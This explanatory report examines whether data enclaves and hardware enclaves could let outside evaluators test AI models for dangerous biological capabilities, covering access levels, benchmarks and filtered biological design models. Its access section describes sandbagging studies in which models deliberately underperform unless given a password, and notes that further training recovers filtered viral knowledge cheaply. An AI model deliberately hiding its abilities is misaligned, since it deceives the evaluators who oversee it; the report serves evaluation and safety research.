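# Can secure data enclaves support outside evaluation of dangerous biological AI capabilities?

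## What data enclaves and biological capability tests are

A data enclave is a controlled computing environment in which approved researchers analyse confidential data that may not leave it. Statistical offices and health services use enclaves to let outsiders study tax returns, census forms or patient records. In Britain they are usually called trusted research environments. A biological capability test is a structured assessment of what an AI model can do in biology that someone could misuse. Several AI developers now let outside organisations run these tests. Such a test involves three secrets: the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and alter the model), the test questions, and any hazardous answers. It is an open question whether the kind of enclave used for census and health records could protect all three.

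An outside test today usually requires one side to reveal its secret to the other, either the evaluator's questions or the developer's model weights. An evaluator who works through the developer's online interface sends every question to the developer in readable form. Contracts and promises to keep no logs help, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evaluator still has to trust that the questions never end up in later training. The developer could hand over the weights instead, but that exposes the developer's secret, and developers rarely agree to it. Trask and colleagues, most of them at Google or the non-profit OpenMined, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights unencrypted just to keep a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) private.

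Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Let P_M be the set of things the model's owner wants to hide, and R_E the set of things the evaluator needs to learn from the owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M what the owner needs to learn from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if P_M and R_E overlap, and it is mutual if P_E and R_M also overlap. Both overlaps can easily occur in biological testing. To learn the most a model can do, an evaluator wants a version without safeguards, the training and filters that make a deployed model refuse or block dangerous requests. The owner has good reason to keep that version private. An owner who hears that its model scored worryingly high will want to see the questions. The evaluator has reason to withhold them because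 questions that leak into training data are no longer a good measure of capability, and some questions about dangerous biology are themselves harmful to circulate.

### From application to released table

Suppose an economist at a British university wants to compare the later earnings of apprentices and graduates, and the records she needs are held in the Secure Research Service, the data enclave of the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS). She first has to become an accredited researcher, which includes training in how to handle confidential data. Then she applies for approval of the project and names the datasets it needs. ONS estimates that this takes about ten weeks, or longer if the owner of a dataset has to agree separately.

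Once ONS has approved the project, the researcher logs in by whatever route the datasets' owners permit. She must be in the UK, and ONS monitors the service continuously and may suspend people who connect in the wrong way. ONS de-identifies the data before anyone gets access, so the records she sees don't include names. She can run the analyses her project covers, but she cannot copy anything out. To take away a table of results, she must submit it as an output, a term that also covers descriptive text and full papers, according to *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* by ADR UK, a British partnership that opens public-sector records to researchers. ONS officers check that the output fits the project's aims and reveals nothing about the people in the data. If they approve it, the table leaves through the airlock, the controlled point through which files enter or leave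 the enclave.

These steps are based on five questions that data professionals call the Five Safes. In early 2003, the ONS board considered a proposal for a virtual research centre where academics could analyse sensitive records under controlled conditions. The proposal came with a framework that covered safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) describes this history and reports that ONS had added safe data by 2008 so that the framework could also describe the files ONS published openly. *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016), the first full account of the framework, traces the name to a Google search by an unknown person in New Zealand in 2013.

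Desai and colleagues describe safety as "a measure, not a state". Each heading is a scale, and a data holder can tighten one control and relax another. The table shows their five questions alongside Green and Ritchie's comparison of three ways to release the same dataset.

| Heading | Question | Open file on the web | Licensed download | Controlled facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | No control | Some: online application | High: human review of the application |
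| Safe people | Can the data holder trust the researchers? | No control | Some: licence | High: compulsory training |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | No control | Some: online guidance | High: isolated environment |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something about a person? | No control | No control | High: staff review every output |
| Safe data | How much risk lies in the data themselves? | Very high: full anonymisation | High: for example, little geographical detail | Minimal: de-identification only |

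In the last column, strong controls on projects, people, settings and outputs allow the data to stay detailed. This makes the idea attractive for AI testing, because a developer who degrades a model before the test is having a different model tested. A census file, by contrast, can be blurred and still be worth studying. For AI testing, nearly all the protection would therefore have to come from the other four controls.

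The Five Safes framework does not specify how strong each control should be. Green and Ritchie mention a UK government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they call meaningless. They also limit their discussion to research uses such as statistical analysis, because operational uses, including AI modelling, present different challenges. Applying the Five Safes to a model's weights therefore goes beyond the uses they discuss.

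Data enclaves vary considerably in size and in how they operate. The Census Bureau operated 37 secure sites across the United States in February 2026, according to its *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* states that researchers need an approved project and must undergo a background investigation and fingerprinting to work at one of these sites. The ONS service had around 6,000 accredited researchers in 2023, according to ADR UK's *The future of the ONS Secure Research Service* (2023). The SAIL Databank holds linked, de-identified health and other records about people in Wales. The N3C enclave, created in response to the pandemic, pools Covid patients' records from health centres across the United States.

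In these four, a researcher typically looks at individual records on a screen. But researchers using OpenSAFELY, which covers the records of family doctors in England, never open a patient's record. They write and debug their code on dummy data, send it in to run on the real records, and receive only checked results. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes using data enclaves for the most hazardous pathogen data. It cites OpenSAFELY, SAIL and N3C as evidence that the approach works at scale, but acknowledges that none of them hosts large AI training runs.

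OpenSAFELY is the closest match to an AI test, in which an evaluator would send questions and scoring code to a model they cannot see. However, OpenSAFELY publishes its researchers' code and a log of every job, while an evaluator with hazardous questions wants the host to see as little as possible.

### The other kind of enclave

To computer engineers, an enclave (or hardware enclave) is a part of a computer whose contents stay encrypted while in use, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read them. Trask and colleagues explain how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. The chip also signs a statement of which software is running (attestation), and an outsider can check that statement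 before sending anything in. The protection fails if the manufacturer and the cloud company collude, if the chip's secrets leak, or if the software inside the enclave sends data out.

In a data enclave, the operator can see everything, and its staff vet the users and review what they want to take out. A hardware enclave prevents the operator from seeing what is inside. This solves the problem of mutual secrecy, but it also means that nobody reads a hazardous answer before it leaves unless the two parties have arranged a review.

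A trial in 2024 used a hardware enclave for a biological test. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, supplied questions and answers about biology, and the developer Anthropic supplied a model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that neither saw the other's material and that the run took under two hours. The trial was tiny. Trask and colleagues report that the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and that the sample was five rows of a dataset. The trial showed that the two organisations could agree on a procedure and enforce it, but neither had much of value at stake.

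### The kinds of biological capability test

Four organisations outside the AI companies matter most here. SecureBio, a non-profit, builds many of the best-known tests and runs them on unreleased models. RAND, a research organisation, studies what the scores mean and designs its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading systems since 2023. It shares its findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to its *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a remit that includes testing for biological risks. In SecureBio's approach, as *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes it, each test should measure one specific capability, and evaluators combine tests into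 a suite that covers a particular kind of threat.

The simplest tests are question sets. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a model reads about a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong, often with an image, and has to identify what to change. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the questions were written so that a web search should not answer them, and that expert virologists with internet access average about 22% on questions in their own sub-field. UK AISI keeps two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. It also has models write whole laboratory procedures, grades them on a ten-point scale, and has confirmed in a real laboratory that some of them work, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

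Refusal tests measure safeguards. SecureBio's BioTIER contains 542 prompts written by PhD-level experts and sorted into three tiers: topics that SecureBio thinks models should restrict, topics for verified researchers, and harmless or borderline biology that everyone should be able to ask about. The same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rises from about 37% to 57% in early November. Refusals also make capability harder to measure, because they don't show whether the model knows the answer. SecureBio therefore leaves refused questions out of its "refusal-corrected" capability scores.

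In agent tasks, the model does the work itself, using software tools over many steps. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median human expert on every task in ABC-Bench, a SecureBio suite that includes writing code for a laboratory robot. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents training data, a fixed budget of time and computing power, and a limited description of a published biological AI tool. The agents had to rebuild the tool without internet access, and the researchers scored each copy on data it had not been trained on. The agents reproduced some tools well and a highly complex one poorly. Memory may explain part of the success, since the open-source tools were probably in the agents' own training data.

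The tools in that experiment are biological design models, which need their own tests. They learn from sequences or structures of DNA, RNA or proteins, whereas a general language model learns mostly from text. About half of the models in Epoch AI's database are for protein engineering or small-molecule design, and a smaller group predicts properties of pathogens, according to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. An evaluator can compare a model's predictions with laboratory results that were not in its training data, but the score may understate what a determined user could get the model to do. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a model whose developers had left certain viral data out of its training. It did poorly on related tasks, but other researchers then improved its performance by training it further.

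A second approach is to test whether a general model can operate such tools for someone without the expertise. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at RAND. Many scored around 80% when asked to name a suitable tool for a plain function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic design problem. The models could operate the tools, though unreliably, and the commercial ones often refused.

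The most direct evidence comes from studies that compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The effect is large on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models answered over 17% of items correctly, compared with about 5% for novices without them.

The first large trial of hands-on laboratory work found no such effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of 77 novices with AI completed a core series of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. Because so few novices succeeded, the confidence interval is wide, running from about a quarter of the internet-only group's success rate to more than two and a half times that rate.

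In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that flawed plans contributed to the failures. This is less reassuring than the conclusion some readers drew from the trial, that hands-on skill is the real barrier. On one task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI started lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The flawed plans often followed bad advice from the model. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial with current models might come out differently. But a study that takes eight weeks of lab work will always lag behind the newest models.

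### What models can do now, and why outsiders want to test them

SecureBio combines the results of several benchmarks into one score per model, the Bio Capabilities Index, using the method behind Epoch AI's general capabilities index. SecureBio's public dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years and shows an upward trend. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse to answer more questions, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, but performance on the questions that models do answer keeps improving.

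The most recent outside test was of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that the model, with its biological filters off, scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. This was about three points above GPT-6 Astra. The newer model did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on one other question set and slightly worse on two, and SecureBio saw no step change. On the ReproBAIT tasks, a variant with no biological safeguards scored between 78% and 107%, in some cases better than the published baselines.

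Scores at this level are a weaker guide than they used to be to which model is more dangerous. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, analysed the benchmarks task by task and found that many tasks no longer distinguish current models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard ones. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of new, difficult questions, which are the most costly to write and the most damaging if leaked. One example is OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, described by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Once those results are public, the test can no longer show whether a model is predicting them or remembering them.

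A developer can run all these tests itself, and most do. One reason to involve outsiders is that a company testing its own product decides what to look for. Even when companies admit independent testers, SecureBio says, they often define the scope and have no obligation to act on the findings. SecureBio does this work, so it has an interest in saying so, but its report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives the argument some support. With the outer filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests in one high-risk set of agent tasks, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

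The filters would have blocked those requests in ordinary use, so the outsiders had found that a second layer of protection was missing. They found this because OpenAI had given them a version of the model with those filters switched off. They had to work fast. The final report came 18 days after they first got access and four days before the release, whereas project approval alone takes about ten weeks at the ONS.

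## What has to be protected and how much access a test needs

SecureBio found the missing layer of protection in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI had switched off the model's outer filters. Switching them off also gave people outside the company access to a less guarded model. Deeper access usually lets an evaluator find more but also increases how much can leak. How much access to grant depends on what could leak, who would see it and what they could do with it.

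The table lists the six main assets in a biological capability test. It builds on Bucknall and colleagues' lists of what a model's owner and an evaluator each want to hide, and adds the harms particular to biology.

| Asset | Who should not see it | Harm if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The evaluator and anyone else outside the developer | Whoever has a copy can run the model, strip out its safeguards and pass it on |
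| Inference code (the software that runs the model) | Competitors, and evaluators who don't need it | Rivals learn design choices, and attackers may learn how the safeguards work |
| Test questions and answer keys | The developer and the public | Later models may train on them, so scores lose their meaning; some contain hazardous biology |
| Model answers | Anyone without a reason to read them | A reader may get help with causing harm, and the answers give away the questions |
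| Scores | The public and the developer, where scores are broken down by question | Attackers learn which model suits which task, and developers can train towards the test |
| Versions with safeguards off | Everyone except the named test team | Users get help that the released product would refuse |

A leak of model weights is the hardest kind to undo. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the case as an example of accidental exposure.

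Leaked inference code does mostly commercial damage. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a company could profit from seeing a competitor's design. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post for the enclave company Tinfoil, note that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

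Protecting the questions requires protecting the answers too. A model's explanation of what went wrong in a laboratory experiment describes most of the experiment, so a developer who logs only the answers could reconstruct much of the test.

The developer and the evaluator have to share some facts, whatever else they keep hidden. For example, the evaluator needs to know which version of the model it tested, because a developer could submit one version and release another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let outsiders match the tested model to the released one without learning how the developer built it.

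### How this differs from health data

In a health enclave, only the health service has something to keep secret, which is its patient records. The researcher's question and code could usually be public, so the operator can watch everything the researcher does without exposing the researcher's secrets. A leak would harm people in the dataset, for example if an employer identified someone and learned their diagnosis. The health service knows whose records it has, so it can estimate the risk and reduce it by removing names or making locations less precise.

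In an AI test both parties hold secrets, so an operator who watches everything will see something that one of them wants to hide. The people at risk also differ from those a data enclave usually protects. If a hazardous answer gets out and someone acts on it, anyone could be harmed. The victims would not appear in a dataset, so nobody could protect them by asking for their consent or removing their details.

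A count of two patients in a table may identify someone, while a total over thousands of patients usually won't. Putting model answers together doesn't make them safer in this way, because a set of a thousand answers is at least as dangerous as the worst one in it.

Other leaks harm nobody directly but spoil later tests. In announcing a pilot in which neither side could read the other's material, Google DeepMind (2026) compares a model to a student who must not see the questions before the exam. Health researchers have no close equivalent to this problem, because a patient's record stays valid however many people have read it.

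### What each level of access adds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of access. It separates access to the model from information about the model and from the time allowed for testing. Access to the model can be black-box, where the evaluator asks questions and reads the output; grey-box, where the evaluator also has access to some of the model's internals; or white-box, where the evaluator can see and change the internals.

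Their black-box category is broader than the name suggests. It includes access to versions without safety training, checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) and the model's raw reasoning, as well as control over the outer filters. A developer can therefore provide much of what a biological evaluator wants without exposing the model's internals.

**Ordinary queries** to the released product let an evaluator measure what an ordinary user would get. This access suits a refusal test but works poorly for measuring capability, because refusals can hide what the model can do and query limits can leave too few results for reliable statistics. It exposes the evaluator's questions, and it carries some risk for the developer because someone who asks enough questions can train a copy of the model on the answers. With biological design models, output alone can also reveal sequences from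 the training data, as *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) shows.

**Versions with safeguards off** let evaluators draw out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They prevent refusals from lowering scores, the most obvious cause of false negatives in biology. Comparing answers to the same questions with safeguards on and off also measures the safeguards' effect. This access creates a serious new risk of leaks, because the test team has a model that will answer hazardous questions, and every transcript may contain something that should not circulate.

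Tests of such a version can still underestimate what the model knows. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a model trained not to refuse explicitly may give deliberately weak answers instead. Shallow attempts to remove dangerous knowledge can have a similar effect. An evaluator who sees no refusals could then conclude that the model lacks an ability that is only suppressed.

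Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it helps an evaluator avoid false negatives by distinguishing a refusal or low-effort attempt from a real limit. It can also reveal false positives, where the model guessed the correct answer. But the reasoning may include hazardous detail that the final answer omits, so reviewers have more to check before anything leaves the enclave. It would also help a competitor train a copy of the model.

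**Probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can score a multiple-choice test more precisely than one who sees only sampled answers. If the model answers question *i* correctly with probability *p_i*, asking each of *n* questions once adds a sampling variance of (1/*n*²) Σ *p_i*(1 − *p_i*) to the score. With 280 questions and every *p_i* at one half, the standard error from sampling alone is about three percentage points, which is as large as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test.

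Asking every question *k* times divides the variance from sampling the model's answers by *k*. Reading the answer probabilities directly removes this variance without the repeats, though this helps less with models that reason at length, because the probabilities depend on the reasoning that came before. The risk to the developer, as Charnock and colleagues point out, is that an evaluator could use the same probabilities to work out parts of the model's architecture, including its internal dimensions.

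Fine-tuning, which means training the model on new examples, lets an evaluator estimate what a thief, or a customer allowed to fine-tune the model, could make it do. It is also the best available way to uncover a concealed ability. Taylor and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested this in a game between two teams. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three concealed no abilities but had distracting habits, such as switching languages.

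The other team had 160 person-hours to find the two models, out of five, that were hiding their ability. Using prompts, transcripts and some inspection of the models' internals, it classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two that were hiding their ability and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it caught the one it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly.

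Training on a single correct example of the task brought out the full ability of every model that was hiding it. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't hiding any ability, so a higher score did not prove concealment. This matters less for a biological test, because a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know how capable the model can become, whatever the reason for its earlier low score. The evidence is thin, because the models all came from one base model, and a model trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than one that learned to hide its ability in some other way.

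Training also creates an altered copy of the model to protect. This copy may be more dangerous than the original, and the examples used to train it may themselves be hazardous. Hurel and colleagues rank permission to change the model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall, because it lets someone tamper with the model's behaviour and remove its safety controls.

An evaluator **inspecting a model's internals** looks at activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input, or at gradients, which show how a change in the model would change its output. The evaluator could use these to look for dangerous biological knowledge that never appears in the model's answers. In the game, simple detectors trained on activations identified one of the concealing models across many tasks, where evaluators using transcripts had failed. The detectors also raised false alarms when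 an honest model had an odd habit, such as overusing double negatives.

With enough activations and gradients, an evaluator might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even weights. Charnock and colleagues say the developer can address this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting the evaluator run approved kinds of analysis through an interface, or by admitting the evaluator to its premises. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) go into more detail in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, where they match each testing technique to the access it requires, examine the threats to remote testing and set out technical and legal protections. They prefer on-site testing but judge that it is not yet feasible, so remote access is the option that needs to be secured.

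Parts of the technology already work. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Tlaie works, inspected the internals of GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, inside hardware enclaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the platform, report that the enclave's protections made the run 33–38% slower. Most of the delay came from the way the inspection software made the model run, and they expect better software to reduce it. The trial shows that the method is practical for a model of that size, but because GLM-5.1's weights are public, it doesn't show that a developer would trust the method with a secret model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes its own design for such a system and concludes that the hardware is ready for use, but that someone still has to build and test the part that lets evaluators study a model without copying it.

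### What evaluators get now

Actual access is much shallower. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues surveyed public reports and found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model. Evaluators also had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, and no leading company appeared to have offered more than that. SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra, at 18 days from first access to final report, but this was still short of the code's four working weeks.

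Some companies were exceptions to the general pattern and had let outsiders fine-tune models or see output probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked and their known weaknesses. The survey relied on what companies and evaluators had published, so private arrangements may go further.

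Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a small update. AL2 provides grey-box access and more information, and is meant for a model with a significant jump in capability. AL3 provides white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. Even AL1 includes 20 business days of access and versions of the model with safeguards off, so some recent tests did not reach the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies.

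An evaluator who knows which hazardous biological topics were in a model's training data can design questions around them and judge whether a correct answer shows skill or recall. That knowledge would have helped in the ReproBAIT experiment, where the agents may have memorized the tools they rebuilt. By January 2026, no leading company appeared to have told outside evaluators more about its training data than the minimum in AL1.

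Deeper access, more information and more time work best together. A team with five days can run a question set it already has, but it doesn't have time to design a fine-tuning experiment, fix it when it fails and run it again. Extra time also guards against false positives, because the team can repeat a test that gave a surprising result before reporting it.

For now, developers mostly decide what is protected and how much access a test gets. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), access is granted through individually negotiated contracts, the public rarely sees the terms, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper ranks audits in four levels by how much confidence they justify, and judges the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research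 Priorities* (2026) reports general agreement among academics that deeper access improves scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can support it, but also notes that developers have put less in place than is possible. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators still have no access to the live systems that developers use internally.

### A filtered biological design model

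Biological design models show what deeper access can reveal, because many have open weights that outsiders can download and test in any way without the developer's permission. Developers usually try to make these models safer by leaving data on certain viruses out of the training set. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built a test called BioRiskEval to find out whether this keeps knowledge of those viruses out of the models.

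BioRiskEval has three parts. The first measures how well a model predicts genetic sequences, using more than ten million from viruses that infect people. The second compares the model's ranking of mutations with about 156,000 laboratory measurements of their effects. The third tests how well the model's internals predict the severity of infection in animals, using 369 records. Wei and colleagues applied all three to Evo 2, a genome model with seven billion parameters. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data.

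For the sequence test, the researchers held back a virus species and trained Evo 2 further on its relatives. After 0.72 hours on one high-end chip, the model predicted the held-back species' sequences about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. The gains were much weaker when the held-back viruses were more distantly related to the training data. When the researchers held back a whole genus (a group of related species), a much longer training run cut the prediction error by about 20% in one virus family and made no significant difference in another.

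The mutation results are the most relevant to how much access a test needs. Wei and colleagues scored the model by rank correlation, where 0 means no agreement with the laboratory ranking and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What the evaluator did with Evo 2 | Correlation with laboratory results |
|---|---|
| Used the probabilities of the unaltered model | 0.034 |
| Used the same probabilities after 28.9 chip-hours of further training | 0.164 |
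| Read the internals of the unaltered model | 0.159 |

An evaluator who looked only at the probabilities from the unaltered Evo 2 would have concluded that filtering its training data had worked. Its low score had already been used as evidence that the model contained little information about mutations in human viruses. After further training, however, the model came close to matching an unfiltered protein model. Reading its internals gave almost the same result without further training.

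That last figure may overstate what Evo 2 learned from genetic sequences. To read the internals, Wei and colleagues trained a small statistical model, called a probe, on some of the laboratory measurements, and a probe can learn from those measurements, not only from Evo 2. To check for this, they gave the same task to a general language model that had not been trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2 did 52.8% better, which puts the language model at about 0.10, so around two-thirds of Evo 2's apparent hidden knowledge could have come from something other than its training in genetics. The severity test has the same problem. Evo 2's best correlation there was 0.46, 77% above the language model's, which implies about 0.26 for the language model.

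The recovered ability was also modest. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked at the time, describes a correlation of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable misuse. The study covered a single filtered model, and its severity data came from one type of virus.

Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 to compare with the filtered one. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training matching protein models with and without viral data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral mutation tests, and the effect grew with model size. At the largest size, filtering lowered the average correlation on these tests by 0.124 and left performance on other proteins largely intact.

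Further training on the removed material restored the lost performance, however, and even for the largest model the computing cost no more than about $80. Anyone attempting it would also need suitable data and some skill. Together, the two studies strongly support including further training in any test of an open biological model. Its users can train it further too, so a low score on the model as released is weak evidence of what it can do even a day later.

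### The case for staying with black-box access

The main argument for giving evaluators only black-box access is security. In a project supported by Google, Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of different types of access to closed models. They rated access to queries and evaluation data as the least risky overall. A developer that offers only queries keeps its weights and most of its design private, and can withdraw access at any time.

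Another argument for limited access is that most people who might misuse a closed model will have only a chat window or a programming interface. If a skilled team with the same access and the safeguards off can't get dangerous help, knowledge found only in the activations may be of little practical use to an attacker. Methods that need deeper access also produce errors of their own, such as the false alarms in the sandbagging game and the probe's borrowed knowledge in BioRiskEval. An evaluator with one week may do better with a good question set than with an unvalidated tool.

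These points are persuasive, but the security ratings cover risks to the developer's model more than the harm its answers could do. In biology, a black-box test with safeguards off may produce the most hazardous text in the evaluation. Even Hurel and colleagues rate as high the risk that someone with query access will find ways around the safeguards, and the risk that evaluation data will be accidentally exposed. Their study also left out open models and specialised models, which include most biological design models.

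The realism argument is weaker when time is considered, because attackers can keep trying for months after release, while the evaluator has days or weeks before it. Access to the model's internals can partly make up for this difference by letting the evaluator automate the search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. And if the weights leak, attackers will have white-box access even if the evaluator did not.

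How much access evaluators get should depend on the result the developer wants to rely on. GPT-6.2 Astra far outscored the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is enough to conclude that it knows a lot of virology without inspecting its activations. If a developer wants to release a model with lighter safeguards because it scored low, a false negative becomes the main danger, and further training and inspection of the model's internals are worth the extra risk. For most leading language models today, it is more urgent to give evaluators versions without safeguards, visible reasoning and enough time to use them. Charnock and colleagues include all three in AL1, their lowest access level.

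### Which tests can go to the model

Data enclaves bring the analysis to the records, and this approach is easy to adapt to biological question sets. Multiple-choice tests fit best, because code can grade them and only a score has to leave the enclave. Open-ended answers, such as those in the UK AI Security Institute's private question sets, need an expert or another model to grade them inside the enclave.

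Enclaves also work well for inspecting a model's internals, even though this is the deepest kind of access. The analysis is code, and the results can be a few numbers, much as in OpenSAFELY. Enclaves can also support further training if the altered copy of the model stays inside and the developer deletes it afterwards. The evaluator would need assurance that the developer had deleted the training examples too.

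Refusal tests suit enclaves less well because they measure the whole product, including its filters and account checks, so testing only a bare copy of the model would produce misleading results. Agent tasks can run in an enclave only if their tools are inside it too. ReproBAIT shows that this is possible for some tasks, since its agents worked without internet access, but tasks that depend on live websites or outside laboratories cannot run there.

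With an open biological design model, the evaluator may have more to protect than the developer. The model's weights are public, but the laboratory data that an evaluator would use to test it are unpublished and must be kept secret. These models are often small enough to move, so the evaluator can bring the model to the data, and the enclave protects the measurements and any retrained version of the model. A single party then holds most of what needs protecting, as in health research, although other differences between the two fields remain.

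Trials with human participants, such as the laboratory study of novices, are the least suited to an enclave because an airlock cannot check what participants remember when they leave.

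## Who runs the enclave and who is let in

Airlocks can't check what people remember, so data enclaves also control who comes in. They approve the researcher and the project separately, and people who disclose what they saw face legal penalties. An organisation hosting a biological capability test could copy most of this. But these controls are meant to stop careless or malicious researchers, and an AI test has the further problem that the examiner may depend on the company whose model it is examining.

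### Accreditation in Britain

The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets UK public authorities share personal information for research once identifying details are removed. The research project and everyone who prepares or uses the information need accreditation. The UK Statistics Authority grants it, and an independent panel oversees the process. The Authority also accredits the enclaves, and any organisation may apply to run one, according to its *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions*.

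The economist who wants to compare apprentices with graduates must first show she can do quantitative research. ONS asks for a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or at least three years' experience. She then takes a free course and passes a test on data security, the Five Safes and statistical disclosure control (the rules that stop published statistics from revealing facts about individuals). She signs a declaration to protect the data, and her name goes on a public register. Full accreditation lasts five years, and she has to pass the test again to renew it. A less experienced colleague can work under provisional accreditation if a fully accredited researcher at the same organisation supervises them and accepts responsibility for any breach.

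Reviewers assess the project separately, asking whether it is lawful, ethical and in the public interest, and whether it needs the data requested. The data owner must also consent, so accreditation does not entitle a researcher to see any data.

ONS reports that in the year to September 2026, the median project waited 50 working days from application to approval, including the time researchers spent answering queries. Making the data available then took a median of another 17 working days. A typical project therefore takes about three months to start, far longer than evaluators usually get with a new model.

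A researcher who discloses information that identifies someone, knowing that this is illegal or reckless about whether it is, faces up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The rule for tax records is stricter. Any unauthorised disclosure that identifies someone is an offence unless the researcher can prove they reasonably believed that it was lawful or that the information was already lawfully public. The Authority can also withdraw accreditation. Draft criteria in ONS's *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation, which closed in October 2026, include withdrawal for negligently letting an unaccredited person see identifiable data. Vetting achieves little if an approved researcher shares a login, a problem that also arises with UK Biobank.

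The training and the public register would be easy to adapt for AI testing, but the criminal penalties would not transfer, because they cover identifying information that a public authority has shared for research. A hazardous answer from a model does not identify anyone, so an evaluator who leaked one would not break these sections of the Act. The host would have to rely on contracts or other laws. The ONS service also cannot currently be used for this kind of work, because its users may not import or export machine learning model files.

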